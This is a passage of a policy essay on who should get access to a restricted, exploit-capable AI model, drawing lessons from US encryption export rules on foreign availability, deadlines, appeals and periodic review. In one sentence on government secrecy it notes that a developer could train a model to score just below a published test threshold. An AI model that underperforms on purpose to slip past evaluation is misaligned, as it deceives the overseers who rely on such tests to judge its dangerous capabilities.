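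Outsiders could more easily criticise in public. Daniel Stenberg could publish his rejections of Anthropic's reports about curl because he maintains the program and didn't need Anthropic's permission to judge them. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert who also works for an AI security company, criticised the government's case against Fable, telling reporters that he had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks that other public models didn't share.

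The government's involvement changes partners' incentives. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, in its WSGR Data Advisor, warned companies that trusted partners might have to disclose sensitive information and agree to keep collaborating with the government. A partner that owes its place to officials may be more willing to tell them about a developer's mistakes, but less willing to criticise the officials.

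These conflicts matter most when a developer uses its partners' praise as evidence. A bank with a stake in Anthropic can still use Mythos to repair its software, which will make its customers safer, but its opinion of Mythos is worth less unless it discloses the stake. Anthropic thinks that outside evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. For partners, whose main role is to fix software, disclosure would probably be enough.

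### The argument for a short, closed list

Anthropic had good reasons to start small. Each new partner is another place where access can leak, and publishing the full list would tell thieves where to look. Vetting takes time, and writing fair admission rules in April would have delayed software repairs. Any fixed criteria would also have been guesswork, because no company had run a programme like this before.

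The government has defended secrecy by arguing that its tests may contain classified information. Publishing a test would also reveal to foreign governments which attacks American officials worry about, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes how hard it is to evaluate systems that can both strengthen defences and make sophisticated attacks easier. Even the groups that wrote to Trump in September accepted that he might have to withhold parts of the framework.

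These arguments justify hiding the test questions, the unpatched flaws and perhaps some partners' names, but not which office takes applications, what criteria it uses or how long it takes to decide. Telling a hospital these details would reveal nothing useful for an attack. The government published its 1998 rules on who could receive strong encryption, even though it was trying to protect the work of its most secretive intelligence agency.

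The argument from speed also gets weaker with time. It was strong in the first weeks of Glasswing, but by August the administration had spent two months on a written framework and three developers had commented on it. Publishing the unclassified parts would have taken very little extra work.

### What the encryption debate suggests

*The Export of Cryptography in the 20th and the 21st Centuries* (Diffie and Landau, 2007) examines how the government handled encryption and proposes four changes to export licensing. Officials should consider foreign availability more often, answer exporters promptly, let them appeal more decisions to the federal courts, and regularly review whether the controls work. Each proposal could be adapted to an access list for AI models.

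**Foreign availability.** Before refusing someone, a developer or an official would check whether that person could already get the same capability elsewhere. The check should cover particular tasks rather than whole models. For example, GLM-5.3 can already turn some Firefox patches into working exploits, so refusing a researcher help with that task would achieve little. Mythos might still be far better at another task, and access for that task could stay restricted. Price and ease of use also matter, because a tool that only a skilled team can operate isn't available in practice to most criminals. Developers or officials would need to repeat the checks every few months as open-weight models improve.

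**Timely answers.** Applicants would get a decision by a fixed date, and victims of an attack would need one within hours. The 30-day limit in the executive order applies to the government's early access to a model, not to how long a utility waits to hear whether it can use one. Automatic approval after 30 days, as in the encryption rules of 2000, would be too risky for a model that writes exploits. If the deadline is missed, the applicant could instead get limited access, or the case could go to a more senior official.

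A developer can close an account, so mistaken approvals are easier to correct than they were with encryption exports in the 1990s. That is a reason to decide on applications faster than export officials did then, at least for the lower tiers.

**Appeal to the courts.** A judge needs a government decision to review, so officials who object to a partner would have to put the objection and their reasons in writing instead of passing it to the developer informally. The judge could examine classified evidence in private. The Center for American Progress also wants judicial review of any restriction on a model, and possibly a power for Congress to override it. But courts are slow. Bernstein's encryption case lasted eight years, far longer than any head start Anthropic expects. Most applicants would benefit more from a quick review by someone who hadn't made the original decision.

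An appeal against a developer would be harder to arrange, since a company can normally choose its customers. Congress could require a complaints process for restricted models, or the developers could set one up themselves.

A periodic review would check whether the list of approved organisations was still doing any good. Developers could publish how many organisations applied, how many they accepted and how long the decisions took, without naming anyone. They could also publish the number of leaks and how many of the flaws found by partners had been patched. A restriction would expire after a set period, such as six months, unless the developer or the government could show that it still kept a dangerous capability from attackers.

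The reviewer should be independent of whoever runs the list, unlike the officials who assessed their own encryption controls in 2001.
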